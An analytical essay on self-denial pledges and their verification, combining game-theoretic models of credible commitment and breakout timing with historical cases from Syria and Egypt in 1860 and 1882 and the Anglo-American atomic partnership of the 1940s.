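# Self-denial pledges and their verification in multilateral technology agreements

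## What a self-denial pledge is and why it is hard to believe

A self-denial pledge is one in which the parties to a joint action or restraint each promise not to use it to gain an advantage the others do not share. Governments have made such pledges before sending troops into a third country, when giving up a class of weapons, and when pooling a new technology. AI companies began to make them in 2026. The name goes back to the "self-denying" protocol of 1882, in which the European powers promised to seek nothing for themselves in Egypt.

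A party that makes a self-denial pledge renounces separate advantage, which is any gain in territory, trade, weapons or technology that it would take for itself while the others keep to the joint course. The parties usually settle that course in a conference, committee, treaty body or round of consultations, collectively called the joint process. The other parties often consent only if the pledge is made. A power that lands troops with its neighbours' consent will still have them there if the neighbours change their minds, and a company whose rivals have agreed to slow down gains from every week in which it does not.

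### Three forms of pledge

In some pledges, the parties renounce a gain but remain free to act and strong enough to take it, as the powers were in Egypt. In others, they renounce a capability, as members of the Biological Weapons Convention do when they promise not to have biological weapons at all. A standstill is narrower than either. The parties promise not to act alone while the joint process is under way, for example by halting nuclear tests while negotiators work on a treaty, and they leave open what happens when the talks end.

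These forms require different kinds of trust. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) distinguishes a state that could overwhelm its rivals with advanced AI but chooses not to from a state that never builds the means. Rivals have to trust the first state for as long as it keeps the capability. The second would have to build the capability before it could use it, which takes time and may leave traces. But secret development is harder to detect than a forbidden act such as annexing a province, because a laboratory is easy to hide. A standstill falls in between, because everyone can see a nuclear explosion but few can see the preparations for one, and a party may use the pause to prepare for its end. Many pledges also carry an exception clause, which frees a party in stated circumstances such as a threat to its supreme interests, so the parties can dispute whether a breach has occurred.

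### Why a sincere promise may not be believable

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the difficulty. Two parties, A and B, each decide whether to keep a pledge or break it. The payoffs run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's listed first.

| | B keeps the pledge | B breaks the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pledge** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks the pledge** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to keep the pledge, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by breaking it. If A expects B to break it, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. A does better by breaking the pledge in both cases, and so does B, so both break it and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each. Exchanging promises beforehand does not help, because it does not change the numbers in the table.

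Repetition can help if the parties face this choice every year and each responds to a breach by never cooperating again. Breaking the pledge then yields 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, while keeping it yields 3 every year. Let δ be the weight a party gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Keeping the pledge is worth 3/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so a party does better to keep the pledge if δ is greater than 1/2.

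All of this assumes that the injured party can still retaliate. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the point with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back without risk, but each prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can commit himself to peace, and Fearon adds that no amount of repeat play will change that, because whoever trusts wrongly is killed. In the table's terms, a party whose breach settles the contest for good gets 4 every year instead of 3, so it gains by breaching however patient it is. This is the danger in a breakout, which means abandoning a restraint, openly or secretly, to gain a decisive advantage before others can respond.

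This table does not fit every pledge. If the two 4s were 2½, each party would rather keep the pledge as long as the other did. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Fearon thinks it farfetched that two states in one would fail to reach cooperation by talking. So it matters a good deal whether the parties to a pledge really wanted the advantage of breaking it alone or only feared that somebody else would take it.

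A party's promise to forgo a technology is much harder to believe when the party wants that technology. In one of Fearon's models, a state can announce which interests it would fight for, but if it can do so without sacrifice or risk, the announcement doesn't change its rival's behaviour. The state would make whichever announcement drew the best response, whatever its real intentions. German leaders discounted Russia's warnings in July 1914 for this reason. The model deals with threats, but the same problem seems likely to affect reassurances, because a party that plans to cheat also has reason to sign a pledge.

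The commitment problem arises even when a party has no temptation to break its promise at the start, because a promise that suits it today may stop suiting it once its power has grown. Patell and Guest define a credible commitment as a pledge that adversaries believe the promiser will uphold. In game theory, the reason to believe such a pledge is that keeping it will still be rational when the time comes. Adversaries can also believe it if breaking it will have become impossible by then.

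Fearon considers a rising state facing a declining one. Each understands the other's motives perfectly, and both would like to avoid a war. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising state would like to guarantee that it will not exploit its future position, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know that the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can. On Fearon's account, it fears the peace it would have to accept later more than any future attack.

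Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how big a shift in power has to be to cause war. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, and war would destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner. State A has a 40 per cent chance of winning now and will have a 70 per cent chance from next year on. If they fight now, A can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 a year and B 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A peaceful split of 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B would leave both better off. But from next year A could expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from a war, so it will accept no less than that, leaving B with 0.44. If B cares enough about later years, it will fight now to get 0.48 a year. Even if A is sincere in offering to stay at 0.4 for ever, B would be unwise to count on it.

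For patient states the condition is Δ(1 − c) > c, where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and c is the share that war destroys. Here 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which exceeds 0.2. Had A's chance risen only to 60 per cent, the left side would have been 0.16 and B would have done better to keep the peace. Powell showed more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to share after each side has received what it could secure on its own. The shift has to be both large and quick, because the parties can adjust their terms as they go if power moves slowly.

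Powell applies the same rule to first-strike advantages. A state that keeps bargaining gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a shift in power. A standstill creates the same problem, because while one party waits, the other could move.

The argument also applies to technology agreements, which neither writer had in mind, if "war" stands for whatever the weaker party can still do: refuse to join, race ahead, or act first. It should not be taken as proof that pledges fail, since Fearon himself doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every workable bargain. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology until that July. He thinks such advantages mostly shrink the set of bargains that both sides would keep, so other problems can more easily prevent a deal.

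### Seeing a breach, and what comes after

If the parties cannot take a promise on trust, they can try to verify it. Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether the parties are keeping an agreement. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, its two purposes are to deter violations with a credible threat of discovery and to build confidence by demonstrating compliance. These purposes overlap but can also conflict, because an inspectorate designed to catch violations has to treat even honest parties as suspects.

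The usual verification methods are satellites and other technical collection, exchanges of declared data, measures a state takes to make itself easier to observe from above, and on-site inspection. The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the magazine of the American diplomats' association, is cautious about on-site inspection. Inspectors may find what a satellite would miss, but the host is a sovereign state that must agree to every element of the visit, and the findings cover only one place at one time. Sometimes even full access does not settle whether a state is complying. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, points out that states may lawfully do defensive biological research but not offensive research, and that the line between them is unclear.

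The question in Roberts's title comes from Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In his RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will probably not deter a violator who expects to gain anyway. In January 1961 he wrote for a wider audience in *Foreign Affairs* that "detecting violations is not enough", because whether the violator gains in the end depends on the consequences of a detected violation.

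As Roberts recounts, Iklé distinguished two military answers to a breach. Restorative measures bring back the situation that existed before the agreement, while punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had kept its word. Restoration alone is a poor deterrent. Suppose that successful cheating is worth 10, honesty is worth 0, and inspectors catch nine cheats in ten. If a detected cheat merely returns to the starting point, cheating is still worth 1 on average. A penalty of 2 for each detection lowers that average to −0.8. The penalty can be small when detection is this good, but somebody has to impose it. Iklé warned that this would require a "double sacrifice" from the injured side, which would have to accept a heavier defence burden and the risk of a faster arms race.

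Iklé doubted that governments would punish a breach. He thought that the world's public would soon forget it, and that the injured party might find other policies more promising than punishing something already done. Forty years later, Roberts was less pessimistic about the institutions for responding, since by then there were standing commissions, inspectorates and a role for the UN Security Council. But he added two difficulties that Iklé had not foreseen. In an agreement with many members, a breach may threaten only the violator's neighbours. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. The evidence may also fail to persuade. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons but could not convince many of its own allies. Ifft, in a working paper for the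 Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms-control specialists, calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran as proof.

American officials have long accepted that verification cannot be perfect, and they claim instead that it is "effective". The Foreign Service Journal offers three tests for the word. The means of detection must exceed the violators' ability to hide. The treaty must meet the country's needs, given the other parties' record and the consequences of a violation. Remedies must come soon enough to reverse the damage. "Adequate" verification is a similar standard, which *The Theory and the Technology of Verification* defines as enough intrusion to convince the signatories that nobody can cheat in a militarily significant way without being detected in time to negate the violator's advantage. Both standards leave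 room for small breaches and for late discovery of harmless ones, but they require detection early enough to deny the violator the benefit.

The New START treaty, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear arms, shows the standard in use. Gottemoeller (2012), who had led the American negotiators, told the Senate that the treaty provided for effective verification through data exchanges, notifications, on-site inspections, exhibitions of weapons, and limits on where some items could be located. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation for refusing inspections, which had left the United States with much less information about the Russian arsenal. Yet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department also judged that Russia had probably been under the ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess had not been militarily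 significant.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that adding inspections to resolve doubt often undermines a deal, because inspectors who check that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. In the paper's model, one state may arm and another may monitor it. A deal must be transparent enough that the risk of being caught and losing the deal's rewards leaves the arming state with nothing to gain by cheating. It must also be secure enough that the monitoring state does not learn so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. If inspections reveal too much else, no level of inspection meets both requirements, even when both states would gain from a deal.

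Coe and Vaynman offer substantial historical evidence. On their reading, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because it expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and outsiders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because of Germany. The period's most successful agreement covered only the building of capital ships, which spies could count without inspections. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their three cases, the last of which is the Cold War, account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. Earlier scholars gave more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home object because the inspections on offer are too weak to satisfy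 them, so their opposition stems from the same trade-off. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss a breach but never raises a false alarm, so the model leaves out the quarrels over evidence that Roberts describes.

### The timing rule

"In time" can be made exact with three quantities. Breakout time, *T*, runs from the start of a breakout to the moment it yields the advantage sought. The detection delay, *D*, runs from the same start until the other parties know enough to act. The response delay, *R*, runs from then until their answer takes effect, and it includes whatever time they spend arguing. In words, the detection delay and the response delay together must be shorter than the breakout time:

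*D* + *R* < *T*

The other parties must detect a breach within the response window, which is the breakout time minus the response delay (*T* − *R*). *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) bases its model of a pause in AI development on the same subtraction.

Suppose a breakout takes 12 months and an effective response takes 4, so the other parties must detect a breach within 8 months. Inspectors visit every 6 months and need 1 month to analyse what they find. In the worst case, the breach begins the day after a visit and the other parties learn of it 7 months later. Their response is then complete in month 11, one month before the breakout would be.

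Suppose better technology cuts the breakout time to 9 months. The window for detection falls to 5 months, so equally good inspections would now detect a violation 2 months too late. Quarterly visits would cut the detection delay to 4 months and restore the margin, since detection and response would take 8 months in total, but they would also add to the exposure that worries Coe and Vaynman. If the parties must respond jointly and need 2 more months to agree, the total rises to 10 months and the response is again too late, even with good inspections.

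Inspectors also miss some breaches. If each visit in the 12-month breakout example has a 50 per cent chance of catching a breach, half-yearly visits may give no better than a 50 per cent chance of timely detection, because only one visit is sure to report inside the window. Quarterly visits guarantee two chances and raise the figure to 75 per cent. A visit after the window closes may still prove the violation, but too late to deny the violator its gain.

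The rule is hardest to meet for pledges that renounce a gain, because the breakout time may be close to zero. An army that has pledged to leave a country can break the pledge by staying. Inspection adds little in such a case, and the pledge's credibility depends on whether the occupier has its own reasons to leave and on what the others are willing to do if it stays.

Anyone judging a self-denial pledge has to ask whether there is reason to keep it even after one party could gain by breaking it, whether the other parties could detect a breach, and whether they could respond in time.

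## The European powers in Syria and Egypt, 1860 and 1882

The European powers made almost the same pledge in August 1860, before French troops went to Ottoman Syria, and in June 1882, while they were discussing a revolt in Egypt. The French left Syria within a year. The British invaded Egypt within two months of signing and kept troops there until 1956.

The wording was familiar by 1860. Britain, France and Russia had used it in the 1827 Treaty of London, when they intervened in the Greek war of independence. Article V, in Fordham University's published text, rules out "any augmentation of territory, any exclusive influence", and any commercial advantage that other nations could not also obtain.

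Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia returned to the formula in 1840. Muhammad Ali, the ruler of Egypt, had taken Syria from his overlord, the Ottoman sultan. The four powers signed a convention in July to drive him out, and later a self-denying protocol. The convention, which Comanos sent to the American State Department in translation (*Mr. Comanos to Mr. Evarts*), let the allies use their own forces to protect Constantinople and the straits if Muhammad Ali marched on the capital, but only at the sultan's request. They had to leave together once the sultan judged that he no longer needed them. British and Austrian ships bombarded Beirut and Acre, Muhammad Ali gave up Syria, and none of the four powers kept any territory.

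Britain still benefited commercially. A trade treaty of 1838 now applied in Syria and Egypt, and Lutsky (1969), in *Modern History of the Arab Countries*, puts British exports to the Ottoman Empire at £1.44 million in 1840 and £3.76 million in 1850. He regards this as the beginning of the region's economic enslavement. The trade probably did not breach the powers' pledge to renounce privileges, since other countries' goods came in too. Britain had the cheapest cotton cloth and did not need a privilege to compete.

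### Syria, 1860–1861

In the summer of 1860, Druze fighters in Mount Lebanon and a mob in Damascus killed thousands of Christians, and Napoleon III offered to send troops. He also wanted to placate French Catholics, who resented his part in uniting Italy at the pope's expense, and to restore France's prestige as protector of Christians in the East. To calm the British, who suspected him of wanting more, he renounced any territorial aim.

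The powers signed two protocols in Paris on 3 August. The London Gazette, the British government's official journal, later printed the practical terms. Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed with the Ottoman government that up to 12,000 European troops would go to Syria. France would send half of them at once, and the powers would agree with the Ottomans on who would send the rest if needed. On arrival, the commander had to consult the sultan's commissioner and agree with him which positions to occupy. All five powers promised to station warships off the coast. The occupation would last six months.

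In the other protocol, also published in The London Gazette, the powers declared their "perfect disinterestedness". They did not intend to seek, and would not seek, "any territorial advantages, any exclusive influence", or any trade concession that the subjects of other nations could not have. They added that they valued the sultan's promises to treat his Christian subjects better, which gave them a reason to keep taking an interest in Syria after the troops had left.

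The sultan had accepted the offer of help, according to the preamble in The London Gazette, and his representative signed both protocols. He may not have been free to refuse, however. The Marlborough Press, a New Zealand newspaper, wrote in *Intervention in Syria* that the sultan could declare the expedition unnecessary at any moment, but that "of course" he would not use this right.

The Spectator reported that French steamers left Toulon the day after the signing to collect troops in Algiers, and that four regiments left their camp at Châlons the day after that. On the third day the French government's newspaper published both protocols, so any reader could see how many troops and how many months the powers had agreed to.

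The powers also sent commissioners to Beirut to investigate the massacres and work out a new government for Mount Lebanon. The sultan's envoy, Fuad Pasha, sat with them. He had reached Damascus before the French landed, and he punished the killers himself, so the French had little to do and therefore little reason to stay. The British commissioner was Lord Dufferin, who also represented Britain at the conference of 1882.

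The six months ran from the signing of the formal convention on 5 September, so the troops were due to leave on 5 March 1861. On 25 February, the foreign secretary, Lord John Russell, told the Commons that nobody had yet decided to prolong the occupation, according to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament. The Porte's representative had said he thought a longer stay unnecessary. In March the signatories nevertheless agreed to extend it to 5 June. The French embarked in June, and a few days later the powers and the Porte agreed that the sultan would appoint a Christian governor for Mount Lebanon. France had stayed three months past the original date, with the other parties' consent, and took no territory.

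### Egypt, June to September 1882

The powers used the formula again in 1880, when they were trying to make the Porte hand over the town of Dulcigno to Montenegro. They assembled a joint fleet in the Adriatic, and six of them signed a protocol on 21 September, according to UK Parliament's *Self-denying Protocol between Great Britain, Austria-Hungary, France, Germany, Italy and Russia*. The Thames Star, another New Zealand newspaper, guessed that each government was "a little suspicious of the other" and scoffed at the idea that Russia did not want land. The Gazette shows that the Ottoman commander refused to surrender the town, but the Porte gave way in November and none of the six kept anything. The British vice-admiral Sir Paget Seymour commanded the fleet, according to the West Coast Times' *British and Foreign* column. Two years later he commanded the British ships at Alexandria.

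Britain and France had supervised Egypt's finances since the country went bankrupt in the 1870s. By early 1882 army officers under Ahmed Urabi (Arabi, in the British sources) controlled the government, though the khedive, the hereditary ruler under the sultan, kept his throne. Britain and France sent warships to Alexandria in May. On 11 June a riot there killed dozens of Europeans and many Egyptians. The ambassadors of the six powers met in Constantinople on 23 June to decide what to do, at first without the Ottoman government.

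The European powers signed the self-denying protocol on 25 June 1882. They pledged that in "any arrangement which may be made in consequence of their concerted action" in Egypt, they would not seek territory, exclusive privileges, or commercial advantages that other nations could not equally obtain.

On 26 June members of the House of Commons asked what Britain had promised. According to Hansard, Sir Charles Dilke, the under-secretary for foreign affairs, confirmed that Britain and France had proposed the protocol jointly. Baron Henry de Worms, an opposition member, pointed out that the precedents of 1840 and 1880 concerned places where Britain had no special stake, whereas the Suez Canal was its direct route to India. Dilke replied that he must form his own opinion on that. When another member asked whether Britain would be bound by a conference decision that conflicted with its separate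 interests, Dilke would not say.

The next day the Italian ambassador, Count Corti, proposed a standstill under which no power would act alone in Egypt while the conference lasted. The others accepted, with an exception for force majeure, meaning an overwhelming event outside a party's control. They gave the need to protect their nationals' lives as an example.

Dufferin, now British ambassador, widened the force majeure exception on 30 June, three days after Corti's proposal. According to Dilke's later account in Hansard, Dufferin told the conference that Britain would count as force majeure any attack on the Canal, or "any sudden change or catastrophe which menaced our special interests". Britain, which had the strongest fleet in the area, had given itself an exception that only it could interpret, and nobody at the conference commented.

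In early July Seymour demanded that the Egyptians stop work on the batteries facing his ships. The Egyptian authorities answered that they had made only urgent repairs and had otherwise left the forts as they were when the fleets arrived. On 10 July Seymour gave them a day to surrender forts for disarming. They refused, and at daybreak on 11 July he opened fire. Cromer, who governed Egypt in all but name from 1883, notes in *Modern Egypt* (1908) that the French declined to take part. The bombardment lasted ten hours. The Egyptian army then left, the city burned, and British sailors and marines came ashore.

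Hansard records the answers that Gladstone, the prime minister, gave to questions about the pledge on 17 July. He based the bombardment "entirely upon the principle of self-defence". De Worms asked whether the protocol had stopped Britain from landing enough men to save the city. Gladstone said that a force able to deal with an Egyptian army of 10,000 to 15,000 "would most certainly not have been allowable" under it. He also said that the protocol was certainly still in existence and that the fleet's action had "in no degree impaired" it. When a member asked whether the government would restore order in Egypt without waiting for the conference, nobody replied.

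About five weeks later Britain had landed an army to defeat that Egyptian force. Cromer records that Britain first negotiated with France and Italy, and that both declined to join. The conference kept meeting until 14 August. Newspaper cables of 12 August reported that it had adopted an Italian plan for joint naval protection of the Canal and had left Britain free to take whatever military action it thought necessary. The British seized the Canal on 20 August and destroyed Urabi's army at Tel-el-Kebir on 13 September.

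### An occupation without an end date

Gladstone's government probably meant to leave Egypt. In August 1883 he told the Commons that Britain opposed annexation, citing the solemn pledges it had given Europe. But he acknowledged that an occupation prolonged beyond a certain point tends towards annexation, and he refused to set a date for leaving. At a conference in London in 1884, the powers could not agree on when the British should go. Britain and the sultan agreed in 1885 that a British and an Ottoman commissioner would report once Egypt's frontiers were secure and its government was working well. The two governments would then negotiate a withdrawal "in a convenient period".

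Britain came closest to setting a date for leaving Egypt in 1887. A British mission to Egypt described the agreement in a 1920 report, which survives in the British Library's *File of printed papers marked 'Egyptian negotiation' between Curzon and Adly Pasha*. Britain agreed to withdraw after three years unless a new danger had arisen, and it would have the right to return if one arose later. France and Russia objected to the right of return and pressed the sultan, who withheld his signature at the last moment. This left them without any agreed terms for a British withdrawal.

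In a 1904 agreement, France promised to stop pressing Britain for a time limit on its occupation of Egypt, and Britain declared that it had no intention of altering Egypt's political status. Ten years later, at war with the Ottoman Empire, Britain made Egypt a protectorate. It recognised Egypt's formal independence in 1922 but kept its garrison there. The last troops left in 1956, after an occupation of about 74 years, according to *The Problems of the Status of British Troops in Egypt* (Khizriev, 2016).

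### The British defence

British ministers defended their conduct partly by saying that Britain had annexed nothing. That was true until 1914, and even the protectorate declared that year stopped short of annexation. People can disagree about whether a permanent garrison beside the Suez Canal is a "territorial advantage", but I think most of the other signatories would have said in June 1882 that it was.

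The wording matters more on the question of influence. The relevant clauses changed between 1827 and 1882:

| | Territory | Influence or privilege | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1827** | no "augmentation of territory" | no "exclusive influence" | no advantage closed to other nations |
| **1860** | no "territorial advantages" | no "exclusive influence" | no concession closed to other nations |
| **1882** | no "territorial advantage" | no "concession of any exclusive privilege" | no advantage closed to other nations |

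Britain acquired exclusive influence in Egypt, and the powers had left the words "exclusive influence" out of the 1882 text. It is unclear whether anyone intended the omission. Khizriev contrasts two British documents. In a circular to the powers in January 1883, the foreign secretary, Lord Granville, gave the impression that Britain would merely offer Egyptian officials advice. A year later he told the British representative in Cairo confidentially that ministers and governors who did not follow the advice would lose their posts. The mission of 1920 conceded that this representative, in name one consul-general among many, had become "the real arbiter of the country". Britain would plainly have breached the 1860 wording, but under the 1882 wording it could reply that nobody had conceded it a privilege.

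Dufferin went to Cairo after the invasion and designed much of this system, in which Egyptians held the public posts and Europeans advised them. According to *Europe and Africa*, he was convinced that the system needed time and that Britain should stay.

Britain kept the commercial promise much better. According to Khizriev, foreigners had invested £210 million in Egypt by 1914, about an eighth of it British and a fifth French. Other powers kept their treaty rights there throughout.

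Ministers also relied on the exception to the standstill, but it fits the bombardment badly. Gladstone pleaded the defence of the fleet, whereas Corti's colleagues had been thinking of civilians in danger, and Dufferin had spoken of the Canal, which is well over a hundred miles from Alexandria. Britain could also have avoided the danger to its ships by sending them out to sea. The exception covers the August expedition more easily, because there had been a sudden change in Egypt by then, although the British bombardment had helped to bring it about. The other powers' silence on 30 June weakens their case, because a government that hears an exception announced and says nothing can hardly complain later that it never agreed. But their silence does not show that they accepted every use Britain might make of the exception.

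In July 1885 Sir Michael Hicks-Beach, chancellor of the exchequer in a later government, offered a more sweeping defence. He argued, according to Hansard, that the protocol dealt only with arrangements resulting from the powers' concerted action. Because the powers had abandoned that action, he said, the protocol "fell to the ground". This reading of the text is the most favourable to Britain, but it makes the pledge nearly worthless, because a party could release itself by acting alone, which is what the others feared. It also contradicts Gladstone, who had said six days after the bombardment that the protocol stood unimpaired. Lord Salisbury, in whose cabinet Hicks-Beach served in 1885, told the Lords in 1887 and 1889 that Britain's solemn engagements prevented it from taking over Egypt.

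So those engagements may have had some effect on the form of British rule. Khizriev gives more credit to Russia, which refused Britain's offer of the Turkish straits in return for accepting the annexation of Egypt. Britain also had little need to annex Egypt, because Egyptian ministers already followed British advice.

### What verification could have added

The other powers knew at once that Britain had shelled Alexandria, without needing inspectors. Under the timing rule, that knowledge hardly helped them, because the bombardment took ten hours and left no time to respond. They could still have contested the occupation. Russia ordered its delegates to leave the conference, and Khizriev quotes its explanation that the emperor would not simply assent to accomplished facts. The other governments approved of Britain's actions, or at least found it convenient to let Britain bear the responsibility.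 According to Khizriev, many diplomats assumed that the powers could restrain Britain later if necessary.

Verification could have helped establish the facts behind the exception. Seymour said the Egyptians were strengthening their batteries, and they denied it. A party of officers from several navies could have inspected the forts in a day. They might well have found that Seymour was right, but Britain would then have had to make its case to others. The riot of 11 June offered a similar opportunity. The Egyptian prime minister was reported to be inviting the consuls to appoint delegates to a commission of inquiry, but Dilke told the Commons that British consular officials had orders to stay out of any such inquiry.

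The larger gap concerned withdrawal, because Britain had promised to leave Egypt once order was restored and for decades judged for itself whether it had been. An international commission like the one in Beirut could at least have given an opinion. The agreement of 1885 gave the Ottoman commissioner a share in the judgement, but both commissioners had to be satisfied, so Britain could still delay withdrawal.

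The powers did create a small monitoring body for the Suez Canal. Under the Constantinople convention of 1888, their agents in Egypt were to monitor compliance, meeting once a year and whenever three of them saw a threat to free passage. The parties also repeated the promise not to seek territorial or commercial advantages, this time with respect to the Canal. Britain signed with a reservation that it need not comply if its position in Egypt was threatened, which in Khizriev's view made its signature almost worthless. It dropped the reservation only in 1904, once France had stopped contesting the British occupation of Egypt.

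### Why the French left and the British stayed

The terms for Syria set a maximum number of troops and an end date. France needed the other signatories' agreement to stay beyond March 1861, and again to stay beyond June. If they did nothing, France's right to stay expired. The protocol for Egypt set neither limit, in part because the powers did not expect to send their own armies. Khizriev notes that the conference decided to urge the sultan to send Turkish troops. When Britain sent troops instead, no document limited their number or set a date for them to leave, and every later attempt to set one required an agreement that one government or another could block.

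Britain also had more reason to stay in Egypt than France had to stay in Syria. Napoleon III wanted credit at home and prestige in the East, and a short, successful expedition could bring him both without a lasting garrison in Beirut. Britain had a permanent interest in the Canal, and each year in Egypt gave it more to lose by leaving. The mission of 1920 spoke of responsibilities that circumstances had "gradually imposed" on Britain's representative there. This is a mild form of the commitment problem described in the previous section. Britain's promise to leave may have been sincere in 1882, but keeping it suited Britain less as its hold on the country grew.

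The balance of force favoured the pledge in 1860 but worked against it in 1882. Six thousand French soldiers in Syria depended on a sea route that the British navy could have cut, and the other powers had promised to keep ships on the coast. The sultan also had his own troops and a capable commissioner in the province. At Alexandria, Britain was the power whose restraint was in question, and it had the strongest navy in the world. The French ships had withdrawn before the firing began, and the Ottoman government was still arguing about the terms on which it might send troops when British troops landed.

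Because the two cases differed in all these ways at once, they cannot show how much the written limits achieved by themselves. France may have accepted a date because it already expected to leave, or because it knew that Britain could make staying difficult. Britain refused to name a date in 1883, when nobody was in a position to insist. But the date itself had some effect in the spring of 1861. Because of it, France had to ask for more time while the Porte was saying that the troops were no longer necessary, and France obtained three months.

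## The Anglo-American atomic partnership and the plan for international control, 1943–1948

In August 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, agreed in Quebec on how their countries would build an atomic bomb together. The United States had the money and the factories, so Britain, now the weaker party, made the larger self-denial pledge. The American president would decide how much Britain had to give up.

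British scientists had been among the first to study the military use of atomic energy, and in October 1941 Roosevelt had proposed that Britain and the United States coordinate their work. By early 1943 the Americans were sharing very little. Churchill complained, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), that the US War Department wanted news of British experiments while refusing any information about its own. In May he took studies to Washington on whether Britain could build a bomb alone. This was a weak threat, because Britain would have had to build huge plants in wartime, within range of German bombers.

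### The Quebec Agreement

The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), available from Atomic Archive, has five clauses. In the first, the United States and Britain promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other.

The United States and Britain also promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. This restricted the United States much more than Britain, because only the United States was about to have a bomb. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, later told two senators that the British had feared reprisals if the Americans used it in a European war. The promise held in 1945, when Britain gave its consent before the bombing of Japan, but this was an easy case because Churchill had no objection.

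Britain and the United States each promised not to give atomic information to third parties without the other's agreement, so neither could approach Moscow alone. Both governments seem to have kept the promise, although Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who signed the minutes of their joint committee in 1947, was a Soviet agent.

Britain made its main concession in the fourth clause of the Quebec Agreement. Because the United States was carrying the "heavy burden of production", the president would specify the terms on which Britain shared in any post-war industrial or commercial advantages. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". Only the Americans could interpret this pledge, just as only Britain could interpret the exception it had announced in 1882.

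People later disagreed about how much Britain had given away. In 1945 a British MP, Raymond Blackburn, alleged that a secret deal at Quebec had given the United States "a virtual monopoly" of industrial atomic development, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Churchill said in 1954 (Hansard) that the clause covered only the advantages the Americans had gained from their own research, plant and spending, and that Britain had always been free to develop atomic power from its own resources. The clause's mention of the American burden supports Churchill, but its phrase "any post-war advantages" is broad enough to support Blackburn. Britain started its own programme in 1945, and the Americans do not seem to have invoked the clause against it.

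The last clause created the Combined Policy Committee, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. Its members and their immediate advisers would exchange all information. Scientists in the two countries would exchange information fully if they worked on the same part of the project. But for the design, construction and operation of large plants, the committee would approve arrangements for sharing information case by case, to the extent that they helped finish the bomb quickly. The agreement therefore did not promise Britain access to the engineering knowledge it would need after the war.

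The Americans had good reason to believe the British commercial pledge. Britain had no large atomic plants, and the knowledge needed to build them was accumulating in the United States, so Washington could enforce the pledge by withholding that knowledge. Britain had no similar way to enforce the American promises.

### From Hyde Park to the McMahon Act

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill initialled an aide-mémoire, a short record of their conversation, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. They rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the bomb in order to seek an international agreement. They also wrote that full collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". This was by far the clearest promise Britain received about the post-war years.

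When Roosevelt died in April 1945, the American officials in charge of the project had no authenticated text of the paper, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for one. Churchill, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, enclosed a photostat that a trusted officer had flown out from London.

Harry Truman, the new president, sounded willing to continue the partnership. On 31 October 1945 he told reporters that, as nearly as he could find out, Britain, Canada and the United States were "in equal partnership" on atomic energy. Hansard (1951) records a British MP welcoming this as "a satisfactory statement of the whole position". In November Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill, came to Washington with the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King. On 15 November the three leaders publicly called for a United Nations commission to control atomic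 energy. On 16 November they signed a private memorandum in favour of "full and effective cooperation" among themselves, and left the Combined Policy Committee to work out what this cooperation would involve.

The committee's talks broke down, as Arneson recounts in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later State Department summary. An early American draft would have given each country the information it needed for its own programme. But the American members pointed out that Article 102 of the UN Charter required governments to register new agreements, which would have made this one public during the UN talks. Meanwhile Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans doubted that it was wise to help build such plants in a country so exposed to attack. In April 1946 the British suggested recording the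 new terms in the committee's minutes instead. The Americans replied that this too would have to be registered.

Attlee asked Mackenzie King to support his reading of the memorandum. The Canadian embassy replied only that Canada had given the Americans full information and that a US official was permanently stationed at the Chalk River atomic site. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, took this reply as a way of avoiding any interpretation.

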